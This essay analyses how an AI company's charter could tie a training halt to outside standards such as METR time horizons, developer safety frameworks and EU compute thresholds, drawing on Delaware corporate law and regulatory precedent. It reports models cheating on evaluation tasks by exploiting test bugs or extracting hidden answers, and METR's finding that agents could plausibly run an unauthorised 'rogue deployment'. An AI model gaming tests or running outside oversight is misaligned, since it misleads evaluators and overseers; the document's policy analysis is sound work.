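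An updating reference has a weakness whatever developers' reasons for revising, because it follows a named document and the company's practice may move elsewhere. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, described new safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) and a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to release. OpenAI also wrote that it had held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, under its safety standards. If these reviews become the way OpenAI decides whether to continue, a charter that follows the Preparedness Framework could stay tied to a document that matters less and less, even though no one has amended it.

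### Referring to another developer's level or a common standard

Larkfield could avoid writing its own trigger by citing OpenAI's Critical cyber level. Larkfield's managers could not then rewrite the level, but OpenAI's chief executive could, for reasons unrelated to Larkfield. If OpenAI raised the level so that it could keep training its own models, Larkfield's limit would rise too. If OpenAI lowered it, a competitor would be moving Larkfield closer to a compulsory halt, perhaps without knowing it. Fixing the reference to the 2025 text would prevent both, and Larkfield could copy the two-part definition into its charter in a few lines.

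Not every level can be borrowed this way. A model reaches OpenAI's High level for AI self-improvement if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with those researchers' position in 2024. Larkfield's directors can't measure that. The level for AI research in Anthropic's framework refers to Anthropic's own scientists and engineers. Larkfield would have to substitute its own staff and baseline, and the change in staff might make the level much easier or harder to reach. The cyber definition doesn't mention OpenAI, so it is easier to borrow.

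A charter also needs to name the document precisely, because "OpenAI's safety framework" could mean either the Preparedness Framework or the Frontier Governance Framework. The Frontier Governance Framework covers legal requirements in California and the EU, while OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The two documents define cyber risk differently. The *Frontier Governance Framework* includes significantly lowering the barriers for attackers in its cyber category. OpenAI has sold models that it treats as High in cybersecurity since February 2026, and some of them may already lower those barriers significantly. A halt tied to this category could therefore apply long before a model reached the Critical level.

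No single developer would control a common standard. Anthropic offers its thresholds as recommendations for the whole industry, but its board can rewrite them, and the company expects them to "evolve significantly". Anthropic would prefer outside bodies to judge developers' safety arguments, ideally under national regulation that countries harmonise. In the meantime, it suggests, standards organisations or auditors could do so voluntarily. It also acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

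If such a body wrote capability levels, Larkfield's founders would have to ask who sat on it. Developers know the most about what models can do, so they would probably supply many of the experts, and Larkfield's own staff might be among them. The staff's influence would be weaker than a chief executive's power to rewrite a company framework, but harder for stockholders to see, because a staff proposal could enter the standard without any public record of its source.

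## Triggers based on an evaluator's result: a fixed test or the latest one

If Larkfield ties its trigger to an evaluator's result, METR's 50% time horizon is an obvious candidate because it is a single number that METR publishes for many leading models. METR introduced the measure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, so the founders could not have put it in a charter that took effect that January. This section therefore assumes that Larkfield's stockholders added the trigger by amendment on 1 December 2025, and that the company's models then got the same results as the real models discussed below.

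### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite, released in January 2026, contains 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that take a skilled person anywhere from a few seconds to more than 20 hours. METR gives a model tools, lets it attempt each task several times and scores each attempt as pass or fail. The horizon measures how difficult a task the model can handle. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's results page, addresses the misconception that it measures how long the model can work on its own.

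METR sets each task's length by hiring professionals to complete it as fast as they can and taking the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs 2 hours and another needs 8, the task counts as 4 hours long. If nobody has attempted or completed a task, a researcher estimates the time. METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of 8 hours or more in its suite, and those long tasks matter most for a high trigger.

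METR then fits a curve to the model's results. If a task takes a person time t, the model's predicted chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, the value of t at which the chance of success is one half. The slope β determines how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that best fit the passes and fails, and gives less weight to each task from a large family of similar ones.

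The slope matters a great deal for a trigger. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which draws on METR's data file, puts Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours for 50% success and about 70 minutes for 80% success, which implies a slope of about 0.6. On that curve, the model should pass about 60% of 6-hour tasks and 40% of 24-hour tasks. If it improved to pass 55% of 12-hour tasks instead of 50%, and the slope stayed the same, its time horizon would rise to nearly 17 hours, which could set off a trigger at 16 hours.

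Improving a model can also lower its estimated time horizon. When METR (2026) changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. METR's method fits a curve that predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there make the fitted curve flatter, and a flatter curve reaches 50% success at a longer task length. If Larkfield fixed such errors in a model, the model's estimated horizon could drop below a 10-hour trigger.

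METR tried several other reasonable curves, and its estimates for Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5. Leaving out METR's public tasks cut the estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model had done very well on a handful of public research engineering tasks. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of them.

The human completion times add more uncertainty. METR found that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. Correcting for this noise might reduce the Opus 4.6 figure by 25–40%, though METR is very unsure of the size of the effect. Another correction could plausibly raise the figure. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data and found that accounting for people's failed attempts raises horizons by 28–47%.

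The reanalysis also found that the doubling time, the period in which horizons double, changed by less than 10% in every variation. METR's evidence is therefore much stronger on the speed of progress than on whether one model has passed a particular number of hours, which is what a halt trigger depends on. In January 2026, METR published a related view from one of the measure's main authors, who thinks many people overstate its precision.

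A drafter who wants to set the trigger below a feared level should also know that equal ratios between time horizons don't mean equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data with a more flexible curve. In the refit, tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

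METR also has to decide how to score a run in which the model cheats, for example by exploiting a bug in the test or extracting a hidden answer. Software and staff flag suspicious runs, several people review them, and METR normally counts confirmed cheating as failure. Metavert reports that reviewers rejected at least 16% of apparently successful runs on tasks longer than eight hours.

### Two triggers applied to three real models

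The table applies a 5-hour trigger to Claude Opus 4.5 and a 12-hour trigger to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each trigger fires if METR's estimate is above that number of hours.

| Trigger | Model and method | Estimate | 95% confidence interval | Halt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | Opus 4.5, original suite | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 50 min to 21 h 8 min | No |
| 5 hours | Opus 4.5, Time Horizon 1.1 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | Yes |
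| 5 hours | Opus 4.5, after the March 2026 correction | About 4.9 h | 2.7 to 10.4 h | No |
| 12 hours | Opus 4.6, as first published | About 14.5 h | – | Yes |
| 12 hours | Opus 4.6, after the correction | 11 h 59 min | 5.3 to 60.6 h | No |
| 12 hours | GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as failure | 11.3 h | 5 to 40 h | No |
| 12 hours | GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating runs discarded | 71 h | 13 to 11,400 h | Yes |
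| 12 hours | GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as success | Over 270 h | – | Yes |

If Larkfield's trigger had followed METR's latest estimate for a model like Opus 4.5, the company could have trained through December 2025, would have had to stop on 29 January 2026, and could have argued for restarting on 3 March. METR changed its tasks and then its statistics, but the model stayed the same. A trigger fixed to the original suite would never have fired for that model. The five-hour limit was well inside every estimate's confidence interval, so the evidence was always close to evenly balanced on whether the model had passed it.

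The March correction changed how METR fitted the curve. Its software had penalized steep slopes, which made all the curves slightly too flat and raised the 50% horizons of the strongest models by up to a quarter. METR had published an estimate of 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6 on 20 February. Eleven days later it effectively removed the penalty, and the estimate fell to 11 hours 59 minutes. Metavert rounds the corrected figure to 12.0 hours, which would satisfy a clause that said "reaches 12 hours", though the unrounded figure would not.

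A charter fixed to METR's method as of February would have made that mistake permanent. A charter that followed METR's latest estimate would have avoided this, but the directors would have had to work out whether a correction lifts a halt that has already begun.

The interval for Opus 4.6 is also very wide, with an upper end more than eleven times its lower end. That is about three and a half doublings, or roughly 15 months of progress, since horizons have doubled about every 129 days on METR's current fit.

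With GPT-5.6 Sol, the problem was the model's behaviour, as METR found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic setup. METR (2026) published all three estimates and warned that none was a robust measurement. On METR's standard scoring, the 12-hour trigger doesn't fire. But a stockholder could point to METR's 71-hour estimate, and a clause that refers only to "METR's estimate" wouldn't settle which one counts.

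The standard scoring also creates a bad incentive when a halt trigger depends on it. If a model cheats on a task that it could have solved honestly, METR records a failure and the horizon falls. More cheating can therefore postpone a halt, even though cheating is a reason to worry about a model. Even if Larkfield's managers didn't plan this, they would have less reason to train the model not to cheat.

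Larkfield could use one end of the confidence interval instead of the estimate. If it halted only when the lower end passed the trigger, it would not have halted for either Claude model, and would have halted for GPT-5.6 Sol only if the cheating runs were discarded. If it halted whenever the upper end passed the trigger, it would have had to halt in every case in the table with a stated interval. Under this second rule, uncertainty alone could stop a run, and better measurement could let it continue. When METR doubled the number of long tasks, the upper end for Opus 4.5 fell from 21 hours to 12, although the estimate rose.

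### What happens to a fixed test

Models eventually become too capable for a fixed test to measure. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with an estimated time horizon of about 17.4 hours, but warned that its suite can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. According to Metavert, only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, and none takes more than 30. METR had expanded the suite a little over three months earlier, and its February 2026 progress report already described the new version as nearly saturated.

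This affects high triggers much more than low ones. If Larkfield's trigger were 40 hours on Time Horizon 1.1, METR might never be able to say reliably that a model had exceeded it. If the trigger were 5 hours, the test could still identify most models above it, since a model that passes nearly every task is clearly above 5 hours. But a company that chooses a low trigger for this reason would have to stop earlier than its founders may have wanted.

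Fixed tests can also contain errors. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath, its set of very hard mathematics problems, which fixed errors in 42% of them. In February OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of coding problems. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and that at least 59.4% of the 138 problems it examined had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. Leaked problems overstate a model's ability and could cause an unnecessary halt, while faulty tests understate it and could prevent a necessary one. A charter that tied its trigger to a score on either original set would have kept that set's errors.

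Someone also has to keep running the old edition. About 85% of METR's tasks are private, so Larkfield can't run the suite itself. METR needs at least one to two weeks to get access to a model, tune the software that lets it use tools, make around a thousand runs and review them for cheating. When METR moved to Time Horizon 1.1, it produced new estimates for only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the old ones. Once METR has a better suite, it has little reason to spend staff time running the old one for one company's charter.

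The same tasks can give different results on different software. In January 2026, METR switched from its own testing software, Vivaria, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. On the original tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 122 minutes on Vivaria and 164 on Inspect. The intervals overlap heavily, and METR thinks the software explains only a small part of the changes in its published figures. But a trigger set at two and a half hours would have fired only on Inspect, so a clause that fixes the tasks would have to fix the software too.

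### What happens when the test changes

An updating reference avoids these problems because it switches to the evaluator's new test. But it also lets the evaluator change what the trigger measures by changing its method. In Time Horizon 1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. Its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. A 3-hour trigger would not have applied to GPT-5 when the model came out in August 2025, but would have applied five months later. METR thought the new suite was better and worth "this slight change in the quantity being estimated". That is a sensible judgment for a research organisation, but it could require Larkfield to stop a run that its charter had allowed the day before.

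On 20 November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that those capabilities are getting harder to measure. The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one task in which models designed new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored the designs and found none of them useful. In another task, models were worse than people at judging philosophical arguments.

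The additions should give a better picture of whether AI can do research, which also requires judgment, but they make the number depend more on the opinions of METR's staff. If a future "METR time horizon" includes many tasks that models do badly, the same model could get a lower figure than it would on coding tasks alone. That would loosen Larkfield's trigger without anyone having decided to do so. This is an inference, and it depends on how METR combines the tasks.

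METR doesn't accept payment for its risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research*, but AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them. Larkfield could therefore disable the trigger by refusing access. METR can sometimes test a model without its developer's help, as it did with DeepSeek's and Qwen's models in 2025, but it tests such models after release, when the training run is over. The trigger would then help only if it also covered further training and later models. METR also doesn't promise to test every important model. Its results page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as models without a time horizon, and Metavert found no entry for any newer frontier model in METR's data file on 6 October 2026.

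An evaluator may also decide that a different kind of work is more useful. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering March to June, argues that for risks from AI acting against its developers' intentions, assessing a whole company periodically is much more promising than assessing one model when it is released. If METR moves its staff to that work, a trigger based on individual models will have fewer results to rely on.

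Government evaluators depend on money and on politicians, who can change their mandates. Suppose Larkfield's original charter had named the American and British AI Safety Institutes. In February 2025, a month after the charter took effect, the British government renamed its body the AI Security Institute and told it to focus on risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks and weapons, and not on bias or freedom of speech. That June, the US Commerce Department turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The new centre is industry's main federal contact for voluntary testing, and its tasks include evaluating national security risks and opposing foreign regulation that the department considers burdensome.

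A court would probably accept that a renamed body is still the one the charter meant, at least where the staff and work continued. The change of mandate is harder to deal with. If the charter required a halt when either institute found a model "unsafe", the directors could wait for a finding that neither body now has much reason to make. The lack of a finding might mean that Larkfield's model was safe, or only that nobody had looked for the danger the founders had in mind.

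### Naming a test, a score or a written judgement

GPT-5.6 Sol is the most useful case for comparing these options because METR published numbers as well as a written conclusion. The table assumes a 12-hour trigger for the two numerical clauses.

| What the charter names | Result for GPT-5.6 Sol | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Time Horizon 1.1 with METR's standard scoring | No halt, at 11.3 hours | Models outgrow the test, and METR may stop running it |
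| METR's latest published time horizon | Unclear, since METR published three figures and stood behind none | METR's choice of method can change the result |
| METR's judgement that a model could fully automate AI research | No halt | The result depends on METR's access and opinions |

Naming a test gives the most predictable answer, but it can tie the trigger to a precise number that METR itself doesn't trust. A clause that names a score also has to say where METR must publish it. In November 2025, METR reported a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Its January 2026 table gives 2 hours 53 minutes for the same model on the original suite. If the trigger were set at 2 hours 50 minutes, only the second figure would meet it, and directors could choose which figure to use.

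A written judgement can reflect evidence that doesn't fit in a score. For example, METR considered other benchmark results and the long-term trend when it concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach the Critical level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's framework. Delaware law probably accepts a finding like this most readily as an outside fact, as long as the charter itself states the question.

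But OpenAI supplied some of that evidence and had the right to review and approve the report. METR had an informal understanding that the review was for confidential information, and it didn't change its conclusions as a result. Still, OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. If Larkfield signed the same kind of agreement, its managers could block the publication that would require them to stop.

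METR obtained better terms for its study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, which ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to METR's summary, reproduced in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed much of the evidence behind them. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help competitors. METR acknowledged that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Larkfield's directors would have better access to their own company's evidence, but stockholders challenging a decision not to halt would have the same difficulty as the public.

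The study also shows how a judgement can fall right on a threshold. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Anthropic's threshold for AI research is also a doubling of the rate of progress. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, as saying that Anthropic seems to have crossed it already. A charter that required a halt on "METR's judgement" would need to say whether one employee's opinion counts, or only a conclusion that METR adopts in a report.

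Some judgements cover several developers together. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they run without people's knowledge or permission, but couldn't hide a large one from an active investigation. If Larkfield had been the fifth company in the study and its charter required a halt when METR found that "a model of the corporation" could start a rogue deployment, its lawyers could argue that METR had made no finding about any particular model.

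## Who should be able to change the trigger

Regulators, developers and evaluators all revise their standards, so Larkfield's founders should expect any halt trigger they write to need updating. The stockholders can update it by amending the charter, or the charter can let an outside body's later changes take effect automatically, but whoever can update the trigger can usually also weaken it.

### How stockholders amend a charter

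Under section 242 of the Delaware Code, the board starts a charter amendment by adopting a resolution that sets out the amendment and declares it advisable. The directors then call a special meeting or put the amendment on the agenda for the next annual meeting. Stockholders can't start the process, so directors who are comfortable with an outdated trigger can leave it alone. The meeting notice must contain the full amendment or a brief summary. Under section 222, the company must send the notice 10 to 60 days before the meeting.

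The amendment needs a majority of all the outstanding stock entitled to vote, not just of the votes cast, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. Suppose Larkfield has 100 million shares, the holders of 70 million vote, and 45 million of those favour a new compute limit. The amendment fails because it has the support of only 45% of the outstanding shares, even though it won 64% of the votes cast.

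A class of shares votes separately if the amendment would harm its powers, preferences or special rights. A halt trigger restricts the company rather than any class of stock, so Larkfield's preferred investors probably wouldn't get a separate vote unless the charter gave them one. This is an inference, since no court has considered such a clause. Section 242 lets companies skip the stockholder vote for a few changes, such as a new name and some stock splits, but not for a change to a halt trigger.

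After the stockholders approve the amendment, the company files a certificate with the state, and the amendment normally takes effect on filing. Until it takes effect, the board can abandon it if the original resolution reserved that power.

How long this takes depends mostly on who owns the stock. The table compares estimated times for a Larkfield whose founders hold 60% of the votes and one listed on a stock exchange. The founders can approve the amendment by signing a written consent, which section 228 allows unless the charter forbids it. The listed company has to prepare a proxy statement, the document that explains the proposal to voters, and file a draft with the federal securities regulator at least ten days before sending out the final version.

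| Step | Closely held | Listed | Who can stop the amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | 1 to 7 days | 2 to 6 weeks | The directors |
| Notice and proxy statement | None needed | 5 to 10 weeks | – |
| Stockholder vote | 1 day | 1 day | Closely held: the founders. Listed: holders of half the stock, including those who don't vote |
| Filing | 1 to 3 days | 1 to 3 days | The directors, if they reserved the power |
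| Total | Under two weeks | Two to four months, or up to a year if the board waits for the annual meeting | |

A real timetable fits the listed column. The fund manager MFS's *Notice of Special Meeting of Municipal Auction Rate Cumulative Preferred Shareholders* (2012) asked investors in five of its trusts to approve a bylaw change. Shareholders as of 2 July could vote, MFS sent out the papers around 9 August, and the meeting was scheduled for 31 August. The period from 2 July to the meeting was 60 days, not counting the time the trustees took to agree on the proposal.

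Two to four months is short compared with the time most triggers take to become outdated. If training efficiency triples each year, the low end of Barnett's range, the compute needed for a given ability falls by about 30% in four months. If Larkfield were listed, its stockholders could vote on a new limit every year and stay fairly close to the founders' intention, whereas the EU left its own figure unchanged for almost two years. The harder part is getting directors to propose a stricter limit and stockholders to turn out to vote for it.

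### The founders' dilemma

The same procedure can also remove the trigger. In the closely held company, founders who control the board could delete it within two weeks, perhaps during the training run it was about to stop. Stockholders in the listed company would need longer, but many of them bought shares for profits that a halt would put at risk.

Founders can make the trigger harder to remove by requiring a larger vote. Under section 242, changing that requirement then takes the same larger vote. If Larkfield's charter required 80% for any change to the trigger, holders of just over 20% could block its removal, but they could also block a correction that everyone else thought necessary. In a listed company, stockholders might block such a correction simply by not voting.

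An outside body avoids this problem because nobody at Larkfield can outvote it. The European Commission, for example, can revise its compute figure without the consent of Larkfield's directors. But it also doesn't have to warn the company, hear its objections or consider how a new figure would affect a halt clause in a Delaware charter, and Larkfield's stockholders can't replace the Commission's members as they can replace directors.

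Even if an outside body can change the trigger, stockholders can still amend or delete the reference, because a charter can't switch off section 242. But an unwanted loosening is likely to last longer than an unwanted tightening. If the Commission lowered its figure and Larkfield faced an early halt, the directors would have a strong reason to propose an amendment quickly. If the Commission raised the figure, the directors would gain more freedom to train, and a stockholder who wanted the old limit back would have to persuade those same directors to propose it.

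In *Seavitt v. N-able*, Laster treated the loss of the stockholder vote as a reason to reject a reference to a private agreement. Governments have faced a similar objection for decades because their regulations refer to documents that other people revise.

### How governments handle borrowed documents

American federal regulations refer to thousands of technical standards, most of them from private bodies. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2018), each reference covers only the edition that the Office of the Federal Register approved, and "[f]uture amendments or revisions of the publication are not included." The same wording appears in a January 2025 copy, FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 1. General Provisions § 1.51.1 Policy*, and the government's online edition, in eCFR's *When will the Director approve a publication?*, shows no amendment to Title 1 between December 2022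 and June 2026.

*Incorporation by Reference in an Open-Government Age*, by Bremer, gives the fullest account of how this works. She interviewed officials at a dozen agencies while working for the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises agencies on procedure. She defends the ban on updating references. In her view, an agency that finds one edition of a standard good for the public can't be sure the next one will be, so it should judge each edition itself. Automatic updates would also take away the public's chance to comment, and might unlawfully hand the agency's power to a private organisation. Officials told her that some new editions change very little, and others weaken the standard or move it away from the agency's purpose.

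The ban makes outdated references hard to replace. Federal regulations contained more than 9,500 references to standards when Bremer wrote, and an agency usually has to propose a new rule, take comments and issue it to update just one. Many agencies don't have the staff to do this. The regulations of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) still cited crane standards from the 1960s. Manufacturers tend to build to the latest edition of a standard, so an employer may be unable to buy equipment that complies with the old one, even though the newer equipment is probably safer.

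Agencies work around this by using their discretion. The Coast Guard approves equipment built to a newer standard if the manufacturer can show that it is at least as effective. OSHA can record the use of a newer edition as a trivial violation. Larkfield's directors have less discretion. If their trigger has become too loose, they can stop a run earlier than the charter requires, but they aren't obliged to. If it has become too strict, they can't excuse their own breach of the charter, and have to halt until the stockholders amend it.

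Congress has set other rules for updating the standards for particular products. For toys, it adopted a standard written by ASTM, a private standards organisation, and required ASTM to notify the Consumer Product Safety Commission of any revision. The revision takes effect after 180 days unless, within the first 90, the commission tells ASTM that the revision doesn't improve safety. By contrast, under the law on swimming pool drain covers, the old standard stays in force until the commission decides that the revision is in the public interest and gives 30 days' notice.

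Both laws let the same agency make the final decision, but they lead to opposite results when it does nothing. Agencies often do nothing. Officials consistently told Bremer that they couldn't evaluate every revision of every standard they had borrowed. A Larkfield committee with the power to reject an evaluator's revisions could also fall behind, and the trigger's meaning would then depend on the charter's default.

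### Canada's rule for a rule-maker's own documents

Canada allows updating references much more freely, though a parliamentary committee that scrutinises regulations objected to them in 2007 (Kirkby, 2013, *Legislative Summary of Bill S-2*). The committee thought that a reference to a document "as amended from time to time" passed the rule-making power Parliament had given a minister or board on to whoever amended the document. It would accept this only where Parliament had clearly authorised it. The government disagreed that such a reference necessarily delegates anything, but agreed that the law should be clearer.

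The Government of Canada's *Incorporation by Reference in Regulations Act* (2015) lets a regulation refer to an outside document either as it stands on a particular date or as later amended. Regulations may also follow an index, rate or number that another body sets, which is the closest match to a compute figure.

Stricter limits apply to the rule-maker's own documents. A regulation can refer to one only as of a fixed date, and only if the document fills in details of rules that the regulation itself contains. Kirkby explains that these limits are apparently meant to stop officials from putting the substance of a regulation in a separate document that they can rewrite without the usual legal examination and publication. The exceptions are documents that reproduce or translate an outsider's text, and other regulations, which have already been through that process.

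Larkfield's founders would probably face a similar position in Delaware, although the Canadian legislators were dealing with regulations and reached theirs by a different route. Larkfield could follow the EU's figure as amended, but could use its own safety framework only in a fixed version and only for detail. The Canadian Act also applies the stricter treatment to certain bodies related to the rule-maker. When a minister makes the regulation, for example, these include most bodies for which that minister answers to Parliament. A charter could likewise treat an evaluator that Larkfield pays or controls as if it were Larkfield.

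The Act requires the rule-maker to keep the borrowed document accessible, and nobody can be punished for breaching a document they couldn't get. The parliamentary committee had wanted more, including public access to every earlier version. Larkfield's directors would need those versions if someone later asked which definition applied on the day a run passed the limit. The Government of Canada's *Statutory Instruments Act*, into which Parliament inserted these provisions, showed no amendment between June 2015 and June 2026.

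### A Minnesota court narrows "as amended"

A court can also uphold an updating reference by interpreting it narrowly. The federal Clean Air Act lets states choose between the national emission standards for new cars and California's stricter ones, and a state that chooses California's must keep its standards identical to them. In 2021 Minnesota's pollution agency adopted a list of California regulations "as amended". The state's car dealers sued, arguing that this phrase would adopt any future change California made, however drastic.

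The judgment by Segal (2023), in *Minnesota Automobile Dealers Association vs. Minnesota Pollution Control Agency*, accepted that the clause could be an improper delegation if read that broadly. But when the agency proposed the rule, it explained that California made only "minor housekeeping updates" to existing sections and put major changes in new ones, which Minnesota's rule did not mention. The Court of Appeals found both readings reasonable, called the clause ambiguous and deferred to the agency. It went further than the agency needed, and held that a major update would require a new Minnesota rule even if California put it in an existing section.

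Segal also relied on an older Minnesota case about a state loan programme that used the federal definition of a small business "as amended from time to time". The state's supreme court had upheld that reference partly because a state agency still decided who received a loan. A halt trigger leaves the company less discretion, since a change in the definition can by itself determine whether training stops.

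If a Delaware judge treated Larkfield's reference to the EU figure this way, an increase from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP would look much more like a major update than a routine one, and the old limit would stay in place until the stockholders voted. This is an inference from a case about state agencies, and Segal deliberately left "major update" undefined. Larkfield's directors would have to decide what the term covers in the middle of a run. The case also suggests that the founders could use the proxy statement presenting the trigger to stockholders to explain which outside changes the company expects to follow. A clear public explanation might carry weight with a court, as the agency's did in Minnesota.

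### Preferred stock and the rating agencies

Corporations have tied duties in their founding documents to a private body's changing standards before. Closed-end funds, which raise a fixed pool of money and invest it, often in effect borrow by issuing preferred shares, and they want a high credit rating on those shares. To get one, a fund agrees to keep enough assets behind the shares, discounting each asset for its risk. A fund that fails this test may have to stop paying dividends to its ordinary shareholders and, if it doesn't recover in time, buy back preferred shares. As with a halt trigger, the company must act when a measurement crosses a line, and a private organisation, here the rating agency, writes the rules for the measurement.

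Funds have divided control over those rules in different ways.

| Fund | Where the rules were | Who could change them |
|---|---|---|
| MFS trusts, S&P's rules before the 2012 vote | In the bylaws | Preferred shareholders, by vote on a proposal from the trustees |
| Duff & Phelps fund, Moody's rules | In a separate document that the charter mentioned | The board, with Moody's written confirmation that the rating would not suffer |
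| Nuveen fund, S&P's rules | In a separate document | S&P alone, if it sent the change to the fund in writing |

The MFS trusts had copied S&P's definitions, discount factors and formulas into their bylaws, so they needed the vote described earlier to replace S&P with another agency, Fitch. For the new rules, they proposed instead to attach Fitch's criteria as an exhibit and to ask Fitch for guidance on assets that the criteria didn't cover. MFS admitted that a trust might fail S&P's test and pass Fitch's, or the reverse, although it expected Fitch's to be more demanding overall. Larkfield's stockholders would face the same difficulty if they had to choose between two evaluators' definitions of a dangerous ability.

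Duff & Phelps Utility and Corporate Bond Trust's *Moody's Preferred Stock Guidelines* let the board change the rules without a shareholder vote if it decided that the change was necessary or appropriate for the rating and Moody's confirmed in writing that the rating would not suffer. Under a similar rule, Larkfield's directors could revise a definition only with an evaluator's written agreement. This would stop the managers from loosening it on their own, but the company would still propose and draft the changes.

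Nuveen's *S&P Guidelines* let S&P alter its rules "in its sole discretion," with no say for directors or shareholders, as long as it gave the fund the changes in writing. This is the purest example of an updating reference to a private standard.

Rating agencies revise their rules often. Fitch Ratings' *Rating Closed-End Fund Debt and Preferred Stock* replaced an August 2013 edition, and a later edition replaced the one from September 2014. Fitch does give warning of changes. In August 2020 it published a draft of new criteria, *Global Closed-End Funds and Market Value Structures Rating Criteria* (2020), and allowed about a month for comment. Meanwhile, it kept existing ratings on the old criteria and applied the draft to new ones. An evaluator that did the same would let Larkfield finish a run under the rules in force when the run began.

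A change to an outside standard can do harm even with notice. In July 2012, ten days after the MFS trusts fixed their list of voters, Moody's revised its method and downgraded the preferred shares of all five trusts, along with those of most similar American funds. Under the trusts' bylaws, these ratings helped to set the dividend they had to pay. Moody's could therefore affect the trusts' costs by changing its method, while the trusts needed a shareholder vote just to replace S&P.

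These documents show that companies have operated under such clauses, but they don't establish that a Delaware court would accept one in a charter. The MFS rules were in the bylaws of investment trusts, and Laster, in discussing preferred stock in *N-able*, disfavored terms that merely refer to an outside document.

Federal regulators' past use of credit ratings shows the risk of this kind of dependence. Before the 2008 financial crisis, many federal rules used ratings to determine which investments were safe enough for banks and funds. The ratings of many mortgage-backed securities were badly wrong. In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress found that those errors had contributed significantly to the mismanagement of risk, and it cited conflicts of interest at the rating agencies, which issuers paid for their ratings. Section 939A required federal regulators to replace references to ratings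 in their rules with their own standards of creditworthiness.

The rules had stayed the same while the ratings became less reliable, so a regulator who looked only at the text of the rules would have seen nothing wrong. A charter that follows an evaluator's findings runs the same risk. METR is not paid for its risk assessments, so it avoids the agencies' most obvious conflict of interest, but it still depends on developers for access.

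### Comparing the expected losses

Founders can choose between a fixed and an updating reference by comparing their expected losses over a period, such as three years. The main danger of a fixed reference is that the definition goes out of date and the stockholders don't amend it. Let s be the chance of that and S the loss if it happens. An updating reference prevents this loss only if the outside body makes the needed change in time, which has chance r. It also adds the danger that the outside body makes a change the founders would have rejected and the stockholders don't reverse it. Let c be the chance of that and C the loss if it happens.

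Expected loss with a fixed reference = s × S

Expected loss with an updating reference = (1 − r) × s × S + c × C

The updating reference is better when r × s × S is greater than c × C, that is, when the staleness it is expected to fix outweighs the harm from changes nobody at the company wanted.

The table applies the rule to three versions of Larkfield, all with invented inputs. The founders set the loss at 100 for any run that the trigger should have stopped but didn't, whether because the definition was out of date or because an outsider had loosened it.

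| Input or result | Listed company, EU compute figure | Closely held company, EU compute figure | Listed company, its own safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| s: definition goes stale and stockholders don't fix it | 50% | 20% | 50% |
| r: the other body would have updated it in time | 30% | 30% | 70% |
| c: unwanted change that stockholders don't reverse | 10% | 5% | 40% |
| Expected loss, fixed reference | 50 | 20 | 50 |
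| Expected loss, updating reference | 45 | 19 | 55 |

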